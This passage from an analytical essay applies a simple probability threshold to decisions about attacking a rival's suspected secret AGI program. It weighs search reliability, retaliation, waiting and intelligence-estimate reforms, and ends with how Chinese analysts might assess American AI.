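If *L* is ten times *C*, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An honest estimate of 15%, correctly worded as "very unlikely", would therefore favour an attack. If a search with a 90% chance of detecting a program found nothing, the probability would fall to 2% and the case for attacking would disappear. Any such search with more than a 60% chance of detection would bring the probability below the threshold. On these figures, better detection would prevent a needless war that better wording would not.

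The rule also explains how two governments can share evidence and still disagree. Israel believed that a Syrian bomb would threaten its existence, so its *L* was far larger than that of the United States, and its threshold was lower.

### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that the attack would work. Suppose an attack costs *C* in every case and a successful one averts a loss of 11*C*, so the net benefit of success is still 10*C*. If the attack has only a 50% chance of success, the threshold doubles to 18%, and an estimate of 15% no longer justifies it. At 15%, an attack would be justified only if it had more than a 61% chance of success. But the 15% estimate comes after a search that found nothing, so the attackers would not know where to aim. They could bomb every large data centre in China and still miss a small hidden site, or destroy the right building after its owners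 had copied the model elsewhere.

Leaders also have to include retaliation in *C*, and China has nuclear weapons. If the attack had a 5% chance of starting a war that did a hundred times as much harm as *C*, the average harm would rise from *C* to 6*C*. Even if the attack were certain to destroy the program, the threshold would then be 6 ÷ 11, or 55%. A small chance of a very large war affects the result more than any plausible change in the estimate.

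The rule assumes leaders must attack now or never, but they could learn more by waiting. Suppose the agencies could run a second, independent search with a 60% chance of success, and leaders would attack only if it found the program. Ignoring retaliation and assuming the attack would work, attacking at once is worth about 0.64*C* on average, while waiting is worth about 0.89*C* because leaders would avoid most needless attacks. Waiting is better unless an existing program has more than about a 29% chance of becoming unstoppable in the meantime. The second search also has to look in new places, since leaders would learn nothing from one with the same blind spots as the first.

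Governments can reduce *L* as well. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead in AGI, much as Cold War governments protected their nuclear forces so that neither side had to strike first. If resilience cut *L* from ten times *C* to four times *C*, the threshold in the simple rule would rise from 9% to 20%. An estimate of 15% would then support more collection and stronger defences.

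### How AI differs from Iraq's weapons

An estimate of a rival's AI program goes out of date much faster than an estimate of its chemical weapons. A chemical shell made in 1988 was no more advanced in 2002, whereas a Chinese laboratory that was behind in June may have caught up by December. If there is a 3% chance each month that someone in China gains a secret lead, the 15% estimate should rise to 29% after six months with no new search. Old reports mostly made analysts too alarmed in 2002, but rereading an old AI estimate may leave a president too calm.

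Private companies also know more than the government does. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan recalled that the company had told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek then challenged this assessment by becoming the first laboratory outside the United States to replicate OpenAI's advance in reasoning. OpenAI's estimate may still have been close, since DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, though only about six weeks after the full version came out. An intelligence agency relying on the estimate would have needed to ask which release OpenAI was counting from.

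American companies also have a commercial stake in the answer, and Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges Washington not to make it easier for China to catch up. Egypt Independent reported that some leading Chinese developers have warned that China may have fallen further behind. Their warnings are evidence against a secret Chinese lead, although developers who want more chips and money have a reason to say they are behind, and engineers at one company may not know about a military project.

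China's AI program has no inspectors like those in Iraq, whose findings the agencies discounted. The American and Chinese governments are only beginning to discuss AI. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), they had held no official AI talks since 2024. American officials hoped to set up a working group of technical experts before President Xi's visit in September, but after many delays the two sides left AI to a meeting about trade and other issues. Even a working group would fall far short of giving American engineers access to Beijing Military City.

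People also disagree about what they are looking for. Instruments can detect a nuclear test, but CNAS thinks AGI may arrive without a comparably definite event. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. The twelve-month definition avoids some of the difficulty, but a president who cares about AGI will want to know whether the secret model is AGI, and the analysts have no agreed test for that.

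Finally, American analysts have recently been surprised, as they were in 1991. Officials told Axios in June that China and Japan had approached the American frontier faster than the agencies expected. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) observed that much of the argument in Washington was about the risk of a future surprise rather than what Chinese models can do now. A surprise is a good reason to raise the starting probability, perhaps from 20% to 30%, which would leave 23% after the weak search, but analysts should still lower the figure when a search finds nothing.

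### Would the reforms be enough?

A defender of the reforms could fairly say that they make a repeat of 2002 much harder. The estimate would put the danger at 15%, state that the search was weak, identify the engineer as an unvetted source and include the dissent. A president who announced that China *had* a superior secret model would be contradicting a document that many officials and members of Congress had read. Public evidence also helps, because a very large program would be hard to hide and the House Homeland Security Committee's finding about copied capabilities, if correct, makes a secret lead less likely. Above all, the estimate would show that a better search could resolve much of the uncertainty at a tiny fraction of the cost of a war.

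In the opposite case, which begins from the same document, nobody has exaggerated anything and the simple rule still favours an attack. The president, not the analysts, decides how large *L* is. If he believes that losing the race would be a hundred times worse than a needless attack, the threshold falls to 1%. A search that found nothing could then bring a 20% suspicion below the threshold only if it had a 96% chance of finding a real program, which no agency could promise. If a leader thinks everything is at stake, almost any honest estimate will be high enough for the rule to favour an attack.

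Such a leader might also act before the estimate is finished, in which case the rules on sources, wording and dissent would not help. RAND ran its exercise about a Chinese crash program six times. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its normal processes. How much time they thought was left depended on how they defined AGI. The exercise was a game, but the 2026 hearings on Iran suggest that real officials can also separate a decision to attack from the agencies' judgment.

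The first case is convincing about the estimate, and the second about the decision. A realistic figure for retaliation would weaken the second case most, because it moves the threshold so far. Intelligence analysts can estimate how China would respond, and a president who asks them about a secret program should request that estimate at the same time.

### How China assesses American AI

Chinese analysts presumably ask the same question about the United States, but the American and British rules do not apply to them. China has published no equivalent of ICD 203 or ODNI's annual threat assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether its agencies state probabilities, record dissents or test their sources. The public material is mainly speeches and articles, which show what officials want people to hear.

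The most senior official to make one of these statements was Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, which threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China or claim that the United States had a better one in secret, and to that extent he avoided worst-case error. But he gave no likelihoods. He also complained about American export controls and praised China's openness alongside the warning, mixing assessment with advocacy as the British government did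 in 2002.

Other Chinese sources comment more on American thinking than on American technology. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say anxiety about China is distorting American policy. *PLA Daily translation*, a post on LessWrong, gives an English version of a January 2025 article on AGI and war from the Chinese military's newspaper. The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated CNAS's *Red Lines* in September and told readers that it did not represent objective facts but would help them understand how Americans think about Chinese AI. The journal could just as easily translate CNAS's later advice that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, or Stokes's suggestion of strikes on Chinese data centres.

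A Chinese analyst would also have better grounds for suspicion than an American one. American companies are publicly ahead and acknowledge testing models before release. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. It did so for regulatory reasons, but a Chinese analyst could have thought the US government was hiding the country's best models, much as American physicists once stopped publishing on fission.

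Suppose the analyst starts with an 80% probability that the United States has a secret model well ahead of its public ones. If a search with a 30% chance of finding such a model finds nothing, the probability falls to 74%, and even with a 90% chance it would fall only to 29%. Both figures are far above the simple rule's 9% threshold for an attack. China would face American retaliation, which should raise its threshold a great deal, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much weight the leadership gives to that. A Chinese estimate of American AI is a secret in Butler's sense, so American agencies might steal it, but what Xi would do after reading it is a mystery.
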